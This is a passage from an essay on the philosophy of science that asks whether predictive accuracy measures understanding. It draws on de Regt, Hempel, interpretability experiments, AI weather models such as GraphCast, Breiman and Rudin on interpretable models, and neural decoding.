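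His case is awkward for de Regt's criterion. After a thousand runs, a scientist might well recognise the characteristic consequences of a simulation without calculating anything. She would pass the test by remembering earlier runs, even if she couldn't say why the wire forms. De Regt could accept this result, because his criterion concerns whether scientists can use a theory, and she can use the simulation. But understanding a model also means being able to work out why it behaves as it does, and passing the test doesn't show that she can.

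A change to the model's structure would show the difference. If a colleague replaced the formula for the forces between atoms, her thousand runs might no longer be a guide, and she would have to start again. Someone who knew how the old formula produced the wire could say whether the new one would too. The best test of whether a person understands a model is therefore to ask what would happen if it were changed in ways the person has not tried, including changes to the equations, and why. The person should be allowed to use pencil and paper but not the program.

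A finite test of understanding can never be conclusive, since someone could in principle have memorised all the answers. But the examiner can always ask about another change, and a person relying on memory will soon face a question they can't answer. A person who understands the model may also do badly because they are tired or slow at algebra.

### Is understanding merely psychological?

Philosophers of science became interested in understanding only within the last 25 years or so, according to Höhl's *Scientific Understanding* (2024). Carl Hempel, whose account of scientific explanation dominated the field in the mid-twentieth century, had given a reason for leaving it out. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), he held that words like "understanding" and "comprehensible" refer to the psychological side of explanation. An account that is clear to one person may baffle another, or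 may satisfy someone only because it reminds them of something familiar. Hempel wanted to know what makes an explanation good regardless of who hears it, just as a mathematical proof is valid whether or not a given student can follow it.

He was right that understanding varies from person to person, but that does not necessarily make it a matter of taste. The ability to swim also varies, and it is easy to test by putting someone in the water. De Regt and colleagues answer the charge of subjectivity in a similar way. They agree that intelligibility depends on the scientists and their context, but argue that within a given context, whether a theory is intelligible to them can be tested objectively. In the predator-prey model, for example, a student who says that the poison will reduce the average number of prey is mistaken, however clear the matter seems to her.

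Hempel could correctly reply that an ability is still a psychological fact, and so has no place in a theory of what makes explanations correct. But this only shows that whether an explanation is good is a different question from whether someone understands a model, and other people can still check the answer to the second question. Some philosophers now want to test their own theories of understanding as well. Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* that a theory of understanding implies that people must reason in certain ways in order to understand, and that researchers can compare these implications with the findings of scientific studies of reasoning.

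Testing people's abilities can also lead to a different verdict from asking whether they feel they understand. Physicists can say without calculation that squeezing an electron into a smaller space will raise its lowest possible energy, and they know many other consequences of quantum mechanics equally well. By de Regt's criterion, the theory is intelligible to them, despite the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, quoted by Höhl, that nobody understands it. Feynman may have meant that nobody can say why the world should be like that, which is a question about the world rather than about physicists' ability to use the theory.

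### People who overrate their understanding

Hempel's worry would be more serious if people could only report a feeling of understanding, because that feeling can be badly wrong. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people think they understand everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. In the first, 16 Yale graduate students rated their understanding of various devices on a seven-point scale. They rated themselves again after writing out, step by step, how some of the devices work, and once more after answering a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock.

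The students' ratings fell once they had tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it again in other groups and for natural phenomena such as tides. The illusion was much weaker when people rated their knowledge of facts, such as the capitals of countries, or of procedures or the plots of films. This suggests that the drop in ratings wasn't just modesty brought on by a difficult task. People seem to be better at judging whether they can name a capital than whether they can explain a mechanism.

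Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate how well they understand devices. Someone who can work out how a bicycle's gears turn while looking at them may believe that she could explain them from memory. She may also know what the main parts do and mistake this for knowing how they do it. People overestimated their understanding most for devices whose parts are easy to see. Just showing people what is inside a model might therefore make them feel that they understand it without making them able to explain it.

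### Guessing what a model will predict

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether seeing inside a model helps people predict its output. They recruited 1,250 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results.

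The researchers varied how they presented the model. Some participants saw a version that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others saw one that used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. In each group, some could see the coefficients, while for the rest the model was a black box. These four groups had about 250 people each, and a fifth group of 252 had no model. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment. The two versions gave the same predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test, rounded to the nearest $100,000, because the researchers had built them that way, so any difference between the four groups had to come from how the model was presented.

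After practising on ten apartments, the participants moved on to twelve new ones. For each, they first guessed what the model would predict. They then saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price. This allowed the researchers to measure two separate errors:

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of that prediction|

prediction error = |actual price − participant's estimate of that price|

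Someone with a low simulation error is good at predicting the model, and someone with a low prediction error is good at predicting the world. Both errors are measured in dollars, and neither depends on how well the person thinks she understands the model or the world.

People who saw the model with two visible coefficients guessed its predictions for the ten ordinary apartments most accurately. The gap between them and the other three groups was far too large to be due to chance (t = −12.06, p < 0.001). People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even compared with those who saw none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people, and found the same pattern.

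The group that best predicted the model's output was not clearly better at predicting prices. In the first experiment, the researchers found no meaningful difference in prediction error between the four groups, although a later analysis showed that people who saw eight coefficients did somewhat worse than the rest in both experiments. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better on average than people without one but worse than the model itself, and most of them would have been more accurate if they had copied its predictions.

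Simulation error is a useful measure of understanding, but it can also reflect skill or effort at arithmetic. A participant who sees two coefficients can get the right answer by multiplying and adding, which amounts to running the model by hand. De Regt's test rules out such calculation, but the experiment allowed it. With eight coefficients the arithmetic is harder, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect how much calculation people were willing to do for a flat payment of $2.50. The researchers could have separated understanding from calculation by asking how the prediction would change if an apartment had one more bathroom, or if the coefficient for bathrooms were halved.

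The last apartment in the test, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen to make the model err. Both versions of the model add $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so both predicted far too high a price. People who could see that coefficient, and so could have spotted the problem, stayed closer to the model's prediction than people who could not see it (p = 0.003). The second experiment had the same result.

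The researchers suspected that so much detail had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The 2021 version of their paper adds another possible reason, which is that participants had just written down their guess of the model's prediction, so those who guessed well had a high number in front of them when they made their own estimate. In a third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model. This time the people who could see the coefficients were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In a fourth, the difference disappeared among participants who also saw a message pointing out apartments with unusual layouts.

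These people may have understood the model even though they failed to correct the price. They could have anticipated its prediction perfectly and still not asked whether anyone would pay that much for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. Answering that question takes knowledge of apartments, and the warning message in the fourth experiment drew attention to the apartment but gave no further information about how the model worked.

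## Why predictive accuracy does not measure understanding

In the apartment experiment, the people who best predicted the model's output were not clearly better at predicting prices. Understanding and accuracy also come apart when one model is compared with another, and all four combinations occur:

| | Predicts accurately | Predicts inaccurately |
|---|---|---|
| Well understood | Newton's model of two orbiting bodies | The Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey |
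| Poorly understood | Neural networks that forecast the weather | The same networks before training |

In Newton's model, two bodies attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance between them. If a light body of mass m circles a heavy one of mass M at distance r and speed v, gravity has to supply exactly the force that keeps it on the circle:

GMm / r² = mv² / r

Here G is the gravitational constant. The light body's mass cancels, which gives its speed, and dividing the circle's circumference by that speed gives the time T for one orbit:

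T = 2π √( r³ / GM )

A student can see from the formula that a satellite four times as far out takes eight times as long. For the Moon, at an average distance of 384,400 kilometres, the formula gives about 27.5 days, and astronomers measure 27.3. The student can also explain the difference. The formula ignores the Moon's mass, which is about 1/81 of the Earth's, and adding it to M brings the answer down to 27.3.

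A student who has worked through the poisoning example understands the Lotka–Volterra model about as well, although it describes no actual population accurately.

Accuracy and understanding can also change separately in a single model. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting network, began with random weights and no forecasting skill. Training made it very accurate without requiring anyone to learn how it worked. Researchers later identified some of the patterns inside it, which improved people's understanding of the model but did not change its forecasts. This does not establish whether more accurate models tend to be harder to understand, as some researchers claim.

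### Forecasting the weather without equations

Forecasters have long used physics to predict the weather. They divide the atmosphere into a grid, estimate the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each part, and have a supercomputer solve equations for how air moves, warms and carries water. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does this with a program called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Nobody could follow a whole forecast by hand, but the program's developers chose its equations and know what each one describes.

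GraphCast forecasts the weather without solving any of these equations. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) describes its design. Its developers trained it on 40 years of ERA5, an ECMWF record that estimates past states of the atmosphere by combining observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to estimate the state six hours from now. Repeating this 40 times, with its own estimates as the new inputs, gives a ten-day forecast. The network represents the weather on a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe, with 512 numbers at each point. In each of 16 rounds, every point's numbers change slightly depending on those at the points connected to it, some of them far away. A last step turns the numbers back into temperatures, winds and other weather variables.

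GraphCast's developers reported in 2023 that it beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on more than 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, according to Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*. In February 2025 ECMWF began running a neural system called AIFS alongside its physics-based system, the IFS. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that AIFS is better for most variables, with errors several days ahead typically 5 to 15 per cent lower. Its rainfall forecasts are about 10 per cent better, so its six-day rainfall forecast is roughly as good as the IFS forecast for five or five and a half days ahead.

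The networks do less well on extreme weather. AIFS predicts a tropical cyclone's position better than the IFS does, but it makes cyclones too weak, so its intensity errors are generally larger. Researchers at the University at Albany tested a specialised Google network on 385 tropical cyclones that occurred between June 2022 and May 2026. It beat the hurricane models of the US agency NOAA at every range from one to five days, according to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), but it tended to underestimate how strong storms would become. In a May 2026 study that Lee describes, ECMWF's physics-based forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind were still better than those of GraphCast and two other networks.

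These networks also depend on physics-based models, both for their training data and for the estimate of current weather that each forecast starts from. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when ECMWF prepared a new version of the IFS, starting AIFS from the new estimates increased its errors in air temperature near the ground by up to 20 per cent. The developers had some idea of the cause, since the new version treats snow on sea ice differently, for example, and the worst errors were in the Arctic. But they found the remedy by trying two ways of retraining the network on the new data and keeping the one with the better scores (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*).

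### What researchers know about how the networks work

MacMillan and Ouellette write that how models like GraphCast carry out their computations is "largely unknown". They studied GraphCast with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the 512 numbers at each point as a combination of at most 32 recurring patterns, called features, from a set of 4,096. One feature was active mainly around tropical cyclones. When they strengthened it during a forecast of Hurricane Ida, GraphCast predicted a stronger hurricane on roughly the same path, and weakening it had the opposite effect. Wind and pressure stayed in roughly the balance that physics requires, except after the largest increase, which produced an impossible storm.

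Other features are harder to interpret. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) studied a feature that is active at the same points of GraphCast's mesh whatever the weather. It corresponds to no known physical quantity, but removing it raised the two-day forecast error for a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns by 19 per cent. Removing another feature, which was fixed to the land and covered a similar area, made almost no difference. Gu and Last suggest that the first feature may help carry information between regions, but a preliminary test did not support this.

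Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, converted the intermediate values inside GraphCast and two other networks into weather maps. All three networks begin with broad patterns and add finer detail in later steps. In GraphCast, using only the first and last steps, without the 16 rounds in between, reduces the error for most variables to between 30 and 70 per cent of the error from assuming that the weather does not change. Beylich and colleagues mention three possibilities for what the networks have learned, and the networks' high scores do not show which is right. The networks may interpolate between past weather situations, solve the known equations of physics in some disguised form, or contain a new way of representing the physics.

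Researchers can therefore anticipate the effects of a few changes to GraphCast, which is a small amount of understanding by the test in the previous section. They cannot yet use its weights to explain its forecasts in general.

Knowing about a feature doesn't necessarily help to correct a forecast either. GraphCast tends to underestimate storms that strengthen quickly, and Gu and Last tried to fix this in seven storms by amplifying a feature associated with rising moist air. When they tuned the amount to each storm in hindsight, the error in central pressure fell by a median of 51 per cent. When they had to choose the amount from the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, worse than the uncorrected forecast's 6.4. Using another feature, associated with rotating air near the surface, reduced the error to 2.5. But adding GraphCast's average error on the other storms gave the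 lowest error, 2.3, and this requires no knowledge of what happens inside the network.

### When a false model predicts better

A true model can even predict less accurately than a false one. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows how, starting from a standard result in statistics. Scientists usually have to estimate some of a model's numbers from a sample of data before they can use it to predict new observations. On average over all the samples they might have drawn, the squared error of its predictions has three parts:

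expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation that would remain even if the scientists had the right model and knew all its parameter values. Bias is the gap between the true relationship and the model's average prediction across samples. Variance measures how much the model's predictions vary from sample to sample. Leaving a term out of a model can add bias, while including it gives the scientists another parameter to estimate, which can add variance.

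Suppose an agronomist wants to predict the yields of fields from the zinc in their soil. She records each yield as a difference from a known average, and rescales the zinc measurements so that they have mean 0 and variance 1. The true relationship is

yield = 0.1 × zinc + noise

where the noise has variance 1. She knows that zinc has some effect, but she has to estimate its size, 0.1, from 25 fields.

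If she leaves zinc out, she predicts a difference of 0 for every field. This prediction is off by 0.1 × zinc on average, so its squared bias is 0.01 × zinc², which averages 0.01 because zinc² averages 1. The prediction has no variance because she has estimated nothing.

If she includes zinc, her model has no bias. The variance of her estimated effect is the noise variance divided by the sum of the squared zinc values, which is 1/25, or 0.04. Her prediction multiplies this estimate by the zinc value, so its variance is 0.04 × zinc², or 0.04 on average.

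| Model | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc left out (false) | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Zinc included (true) | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

The false model wins because 25 fields are too few to measure such a small effect. The estimate has a standard error of 0.2, twice the size of the effect itself. If the noise follows a bell curve, about three samples in ten would even lead her to conclude that zinc lowers the yield. With one predictor, Shmueli's general condition for leaving it out reduces to

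noise variance > effect² × number of observations

which here is 1 > 0.25. The true model would become the better one with more than 100 fields. Shmueli notes that false, simpler models also do well when the predictors are highly correlated with one another.

The false model's advantage is only about 3 per cent of the total error, and it depends on the agronomist not knowing the size of the effect. Someone who knew that the effect was 0.1 would have an expected error of 1.00 and beat both models. But scientists seldom know such numbers in advance, so they cannot infer from a model's better predictions that it is truer. The agronomist understands both models completely and knows which is true, but she should still use the false one if she wants accurate predictions from 25 fields' worth of data.

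Scoring forecasts by squared error can favour a forecast of weather that cannot happen. Suppose a band of rain will drop 10 millimetres on one of two towns and none on the other, with equal chances for each. A forecaster who picks one town has no error half the time and a squared error of 10² + 10² = 200 the other half, for an average of 100. One who predicts 5 millimetres in each town always has a squared error of 5² + 5² = 50, even though the rain cannot fall on both.

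The second version of AIFS smooths its forecasts less than the first. Its scores based on squared error are slightly worse, but Chantry and colleagues still consider it more useful. It also represents the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, more realistically. Clare and colleagues report that gains of this kind did not lead directly to better scores.

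Shmueli recommends that researchers report a model's explanatory power and its predictive accuracy separately. She uses "explanatory power" to mean roughly how well a model captures the causes proposed by a theory, which is different from how well anyone understands the model. Researchers often neglect to test predictive accuracy. Shmueli and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made claims about prediction. Only seven of these had built or tested a predictive model properly.

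### Explaining and predicting as one activity

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. In their view, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and facts about the circumstances. An astronomer can explain a lunar eclipse by deducing from Newton's laws and earlier positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon that the Moon had to pass through the Earth's shadow. If she had made the same deduction a year before the eclipse, it would have been a prediction.

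According to Carl Hempel's symmetry thesis, every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. The second claim is harder to defend. A sailor can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Hempel later treated the second claim as an open question. The first claim has problems too. Darwin's theory explains a great deal about living things, but biologists could not have used it to predict most of the species that evolved.

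Accuracy would not measure understanding even if Hempel and Oppenheim were right. They were writing about predictions deduced from stated laws, and anyone who makes such a deduction can say which laws and facts the result depends on. GraphCast's forecasts follow from its weights, but nobody has shown that those weights express any laws. So by Hempel and Oppenheim's standard, its forecasts explain nothing, however accurate they are.

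*Applied Mathematical Logic For The Practicing Researcher*, an essay posted on LessWrong, defines understanding a phenomenon as being able to predict its next state from its present one better than chance. By this definition, understanding ranges from none at chance level to complete at perfect accuracy. A neural network that predicts some of a brain's activity therefore provides some understanding of the brain, even if nobody can see how the network works.

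This definition has advantages. It is usually easy to check whether a prediction came true, whereas people's sense of their own understanding is unreliable, as the experiments with zips and toilets showed. The definition also stops scientists from arguing about whether a model is "good" without saying what would count as success. But it is easy to satisfy, as the essay admits. Someone who always predicts that tomorrow's weather will be like today's does better than chance, and so, by this definition, understands the weather a little.

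A defender could accept that result because the understanding involved is slight. Models that help people understand but predict badly are a more serious problem. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, argue that a theory can provide some understanding by getting some of the important causes right, even if most of its claims about observable events are wrong. They add that demanding accuracy first may lead scientists to reject the theory that would have helped them most.

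The essay's definition also doesn't specify who makes the prediction. Asking people to predict what a model will do can test their understanding of it, as in the previous section, because they have to work out the answer themselves. But when a forecaster runs AIFS, the network computes the forecast, which would be just as accurate if she had no idea how the network worked.

### The oracle that is always right

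In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that always correctly predicts the outcome of a particle physics experiment, the products of a chemical reaction or the function of a protein. It would revolutionise science and technology. In their view, scientists would still not be satisfied, because they would also want to grasp how the oracle made its predictions and develop a feel for what happens in particular situations.

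A chemist with access to this oracle would understand chemistry completely by the LessWrong essay's definition. But she might understand none of it by de Regt's criterion, which Krenn and colleagues adopt, because she would have to consult the oracle about every new reaction. Krenn and colleagues similarly imagine that someone discovers the best possible material for storing energy. Chemists would then have much better batteries, but they would gain no new understanding if they could not use the principles behind the material in other contexts. Krenn and colleagues also wrote that AlphaFold, DeepMind's network for predicting protein structures, was an oracle of this kind at the time.

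A defender of the definition can answer that the scientists' dissatisfaction proves little. Many of Newton's contemporaries were dissatisfied with his theory of gravity because it gave no mechanism for the force, but later physicists accepted the theory without one. Perhaps scientists would get used to the oracle as well.

But the chemist also lacks the ability to run a theory in her head. An article in The Transmitter, *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, points out that scientists can do this with a good theory because it is a short description of many observations. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, for example, describes a nerve impulse with four variables. If the chemist wanted a molecule with some new property, she could ask about one candidate after another, but she would have no idea where to start.

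A better defence is that she could learn from the oracle by changing one ingredient at a time, asking what would happen, and finding regularities far faster than in a laboratory. Krenn and colleagues hope that computers will help scientists similarly, by providing data and surprises that people turn into understanding. However, two chemists could ask the oracle the same questions, and one might find the regularities while the other only recorded the answers. The oracle would be perfectly accurate for both, so the difference between them cannot be a difference in predictive accuracy.

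The defender could change the definition to count only predictions people work out for themselves, including predictions about conditions new to them. This would classify both chemists correctly, and it is close to the test in the previous section. But the defender would also have to give up the claim that a black-box network provides understanding just by predicting well, because its error on held-out data would no longer measure what anyone understands.

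## Whether more accurate models must be harder to understand

Newton's model of two orbiting bodies is both accurate and easy to follow, so an accurate model doesn't have to be hard to understand. Many researchers nevertheless believe that on difficult problems, better predictions usually require a model that is harder to understand.

### One tree or a hundred

The statistician Leo Breiman gave a well-known statement of this view in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which compares decision trees with forests. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 65, and each chain of answers ends in a prediction. In the late 1970s Breiman grew a large tree to analyse delays in Colorado's criminal courts and explained it to a group of the state's judges. One of its questions was whether a case came from District N, where delays were longer. Breiman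 did not comment on this, but as he left he heard one judge tell another that he had always known District N was slow.

A random forest is a collection of perhaps 100 trees. A program grows them from the same data, but restricts each question to a random selection of the variables. Each tree then votes on a new case, and the majority vote becomes the forest's prediction. A single tree depends heavily on which cases happen to be in the sample. Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. Voting evens out these differences, which reduces the variance of the predictions.

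The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten of Breiman's data sets. These are the percentages of test cases that each method misclassified on five of them:

| Data set | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. A person can read each tree in a forest, but to explain the forest's prediction they would have to follow a hundred chains of questions and count the votes. Breiman concluded that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods, and called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. He advised statisticians to aim for accuracy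 first and try to understand the model afterwards.

Breiman's comparison shows only that forests beat the trees grown by CART, a program he had helped to develop in 1984. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that better trees may have existed that CART could not find, because it relies on rules of thumb to choose and prune its questions. At each point, CART picks the question that best separates the cases there, without considering the tree as a whole.

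Suppose a pump fails whenever exactly one of its two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. The pump then fails half the time whether a given valve is open or closed. A program that looks for the best single question will therefore pass over both valves, although a tree that used both would predict every failure. Finding such trees reliably requires searching through whole trees, which was impractical in 1984. Rudin reports that programs can now find small, accurate trees within minutes, even for large data sets.

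### Why noise favours simple models

Rudin also turns one of Breiman's own observations against him. He had noticed that many different models often have almost the same error. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a linear regression, for example, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses tell very different stories about the same incident. The Rashomon set consists of all the models f in some class whose error is within a chosen margin ε of the best:

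Rashomon set = { f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

Breiman took the effect to mean that a statistician with a well-fitting equation could not conclude that nature works that way, since a different equation might fit equally well. Rudin concludes that if many models are about equally accurate, some of them are likely to be simple. A complicated curve that fits the data has many close neighbours, some of them smoother. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain all the curves within a certain distance of that curve, it will usually contain some of the smoother ones.

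The set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that cases with identical measurements can turn out differently. Suppose a complex model predicts that a certain group of patients will return to hospital within a month, a simple model predicts that they won't, and the two models make the same predictions for all other patients. The group makes up 10 per cent of all patients, and 52 per cent of its members return. The complex model is wrong about 48 per cent of the group and the simple one about 52 per cent, so their overall error rates differ by only 0.4 percentage points. If every member of the group returned, the simple model's overall error rate would be 10 points higher than the complex model's.

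Noise also leads modellers to restrict themselves to simpler models, because it makes complex ones do worse on new data. A larger share of these simpler models are about equally good.

Rudin learned this from practice. From 2007 her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, using repair tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground equipment that went back to the 1880s. More complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. For most other noisy problems she recommends something slightly more flexible, such as a small tree or a generalised additive model:

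score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve that people can plot and inspect. In a linear model of reoffending, the score changes by the same amount with each year of age, but a curve can fall and then level off. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy partly because the only simple models he considered were linear ones and CART trees.

Her argument does not guarantee that a simple, accurate model exists for a given data set. It requires that the Rashomon set be large and that simple functions can closely approximate the complex ones. Rudin also advocates for interpretable models, and much of the evidence she cites comes from methods that she and her colleagues developed. But Breiman's table fits her account fairly well. On the diabetes data, the forest was barely more accurate than the tree and still misclassified almost a quarter of the cases. The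 forest was far more accurate than the tree on letters and digits, which people can usually read without any doubt.

Models small enough for Rudin to consider interpretable can still be hard for their users to understand. In the apartment experiment, people who saw all eight coefficients of a linear model were worse at guessing its predictions than people who saw none. The predictions of an additive model with dozens of curves might be even harder to guess, although a doctor could study each curve separately.

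### Images, language and weather

Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language processing. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance, so there is little noise to hide a simple model's mistakes. Simple functions also approximate the right answer very poorly. Moving the chair slightly to the left changes the brightness of thousands of pixels but not the answer, and no short list of rules about individual pixels can allow for this. Language is difficult for a similar reason, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it.

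Neural networks have sorted photographs much more accurately than earlier programs. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, describe an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate of 16.4 per cent. The previous year's winner, which was not a neural network, had an error rate of 25.8 per cent. Later networks brought the error below 1 per cent.

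Weather forecasting is a mixed case. ECMWF's neural network predicts most variables more accurately than its physics-based program does, but not the intensity of tropical cyclones. The physics-based program isn't simple either.

### Decoding movement from the brain

Neuroscientists have tried both simple and complex models on the same problem. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, traces the history of decoders, programs that turn recordings from the brain's motor cortex into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. An early one, the population vector algorithm of 1986, assumes that each neuron fires most when the person intends to move in a particular direction. It gives every neuron an arrow in that direction, makes the arrow longer the faster the neuron fires, and adds up the arrows:

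predicted movement = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ

Here r is a neuron's firing rate and d is its preferred direction. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires strongly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, the predicted movement is down and slightly to the left. A neuroscientist can see without calculating that more firing from the second neuron would turn the predicted movement further left, so the model passes de Regt's test. Some of the model's assumptions are false, for example that the neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread.

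In 2006 researchers introduced a decoder based on the Kalman filter. It still relates firing to movement linearly, but it smooths out noise by combining each new reading with a prediction of where the movement is heading. A research group later trained a recurrent neural network, which has feedback loops, on the same task. Users reached their targets faster with it than with a Kalman filter, but its builders could not describe how a change in firing would change the movement.

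Chirimuuta finds the same development in models of vision. Simple models that add up the light falling on different parts of a cell's visual field predict its response to dots and bars fairly well but fail on natural scenes. A neural network trained only on retinal cells' responses to random flicker, like the snow on an untuned television, predicted their responses to natural scenes fairly well.

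She argues that this pattern is not a historical accident. The older models are intelligible for four reasons: scientists can draw them as circuits, they rest on explicit assumptions about what neurons do, their outputs are roughly proportional to their inputs, and their builders know the function they compute. Neural networks are accurate because they closely approximate the very complicated functions that real neurons compute, and that complexity makes the networks hard to understand. Even if researchers wrote out a trained network's function in full, it would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the older models, so a neuroscientist still couldn't tell from the equation what changing one variable would do.

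Chirimuuta expects the trade-off where a system has complicated nonlinear dependencies and scientists want to predict its behaviour outside the laboratory, but she does not claim that it holds everywhere. She has also considered Rudin's work, which includes an interpretable image classifier about as accurate as ordinary networks. Chirimuuta replies that such a classifier can show which features of a picture influenced its decision, whereas neuroscientists want to know what function the neurons compute.

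A more recent decoder challenges her account in her own field. *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding* describes MINT, which its developers tested on nine sets of recordings from primates. MINT treats the activity of all the recorded neurons at one moment as a point, and their activity during a movement as a path. It stores paths from earlier movements and the behaviour that accompanied them. Given new activity, it estimates the most likely position on or between the stored paths and outputs the corresponding behaviour.

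MINT did better than the other interpretable decoders in every comparison, and better than neural networks and other highly flexible methods in 37 of 42. Its design is based on findings about the motor cortex. For example, a monkey's neural activity can be very different when it pedals forwards than when it pedals backwards, even at moments when its hand is moving in the same way. Older decoders assume that some pattern of activity reliably goes with each velocity, so they can do badly when that is false. Perhaps they did worse than neural networks because their assumptions were wrong, not because they were simple.

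Chirimuuta could answer that MINT is harder to understand than the population vector. MINT's calculations are simple and its assumptions explicit, but a user can't tell at a glance how the decoded movement would change if one neuron fired faster. So MINT does not remove the trade-off entirely. But it shows that an accurate decoder need not be as opaque as a neural network, at least on these recordings, and that learning more about the target can improve accuracy without making the model unreadable.

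### Understanding the brain with a difficult model

Chirimuuta holds that accurate neural networks also contribute less to scientists' understanding of the brain. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner accept that a more accurate model may be harder to understand, but reject Chirimuuta's further claim. They argue that how easily scientists can understand a model is different from how much it can help them understand a phenomenon.

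In their example, a system's behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model uses only two, and he adds them in his head perfectly:

Bob's prediction = x₁ + x₂

Alice's model includes all five, but she always leaves out the last one, so what she tries to work out is

Alice's prediction = 0.8x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Alice also makes arithmetic mistakes and sometimes mixes up the multipliers. She understands her model only partly, while Bob understands his completely, but her predictions are better. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, she understands the phenomenon better than Bob does.

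The example shows that a partial understanding of a good model can be more useful than a complete understanding of a poor one. It is less convincing for neural networks, because Alice's model is easy to understand in part. She knows what each term stands for, and forgetting one leaves the others intact. Someone who knew four-fifths of the weights in a large network might not be able to predict anything.

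Crook and Kästner agree that whether complex models deepen scientists' understanding is an empirical question. One of their examples is a 2022 study of working memory by Kozachkov and colleagues, who trained networks to remember items for a short time. Some networks had connections whose strength could change briefly during the task, and others did not. Both kinds coped with distractions, but those with changeable connections were less disrupted by losing connections, and their activity was more like that of a primate's prefrontal cortex. The researchers learned this by comparing the networks, without working out what every weight did. They still needed evidence from real brains, since a network may not work the same way as the brain it models.

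Chirimuuta is probably right that the most accurate single model of a complicated neural system will be hard to understand. That doesn't mean neuroscience as a whole has to choose between prediction and understanding, because scientists rarely rely on a single model, as Crook and Kästner point out.

### Held's hierarchy

The climate scientist Isaac Held made a practical proposal of this kind in *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005). Climate modellers try to make their simulations more realistic by adding processes such as cloud formation, but this makes it harder to explain why a simulation behaves as it does. Held accepted that they need detailed models for prediction, but proposed that they also study a hierarchy of simpler models, each of which leaves out some of what the more detailed ones contain. He compared these with the bacteria, fruit flies and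 mice that biologists study to understand human beings, although climate scientists have to build their simpler systems themselves.

The bottom of such a hierarchy can be a single equation. If the Earth radiates as much energy as it absorbs from the Sun, then

S(1 − α) / 4 = σT⁴

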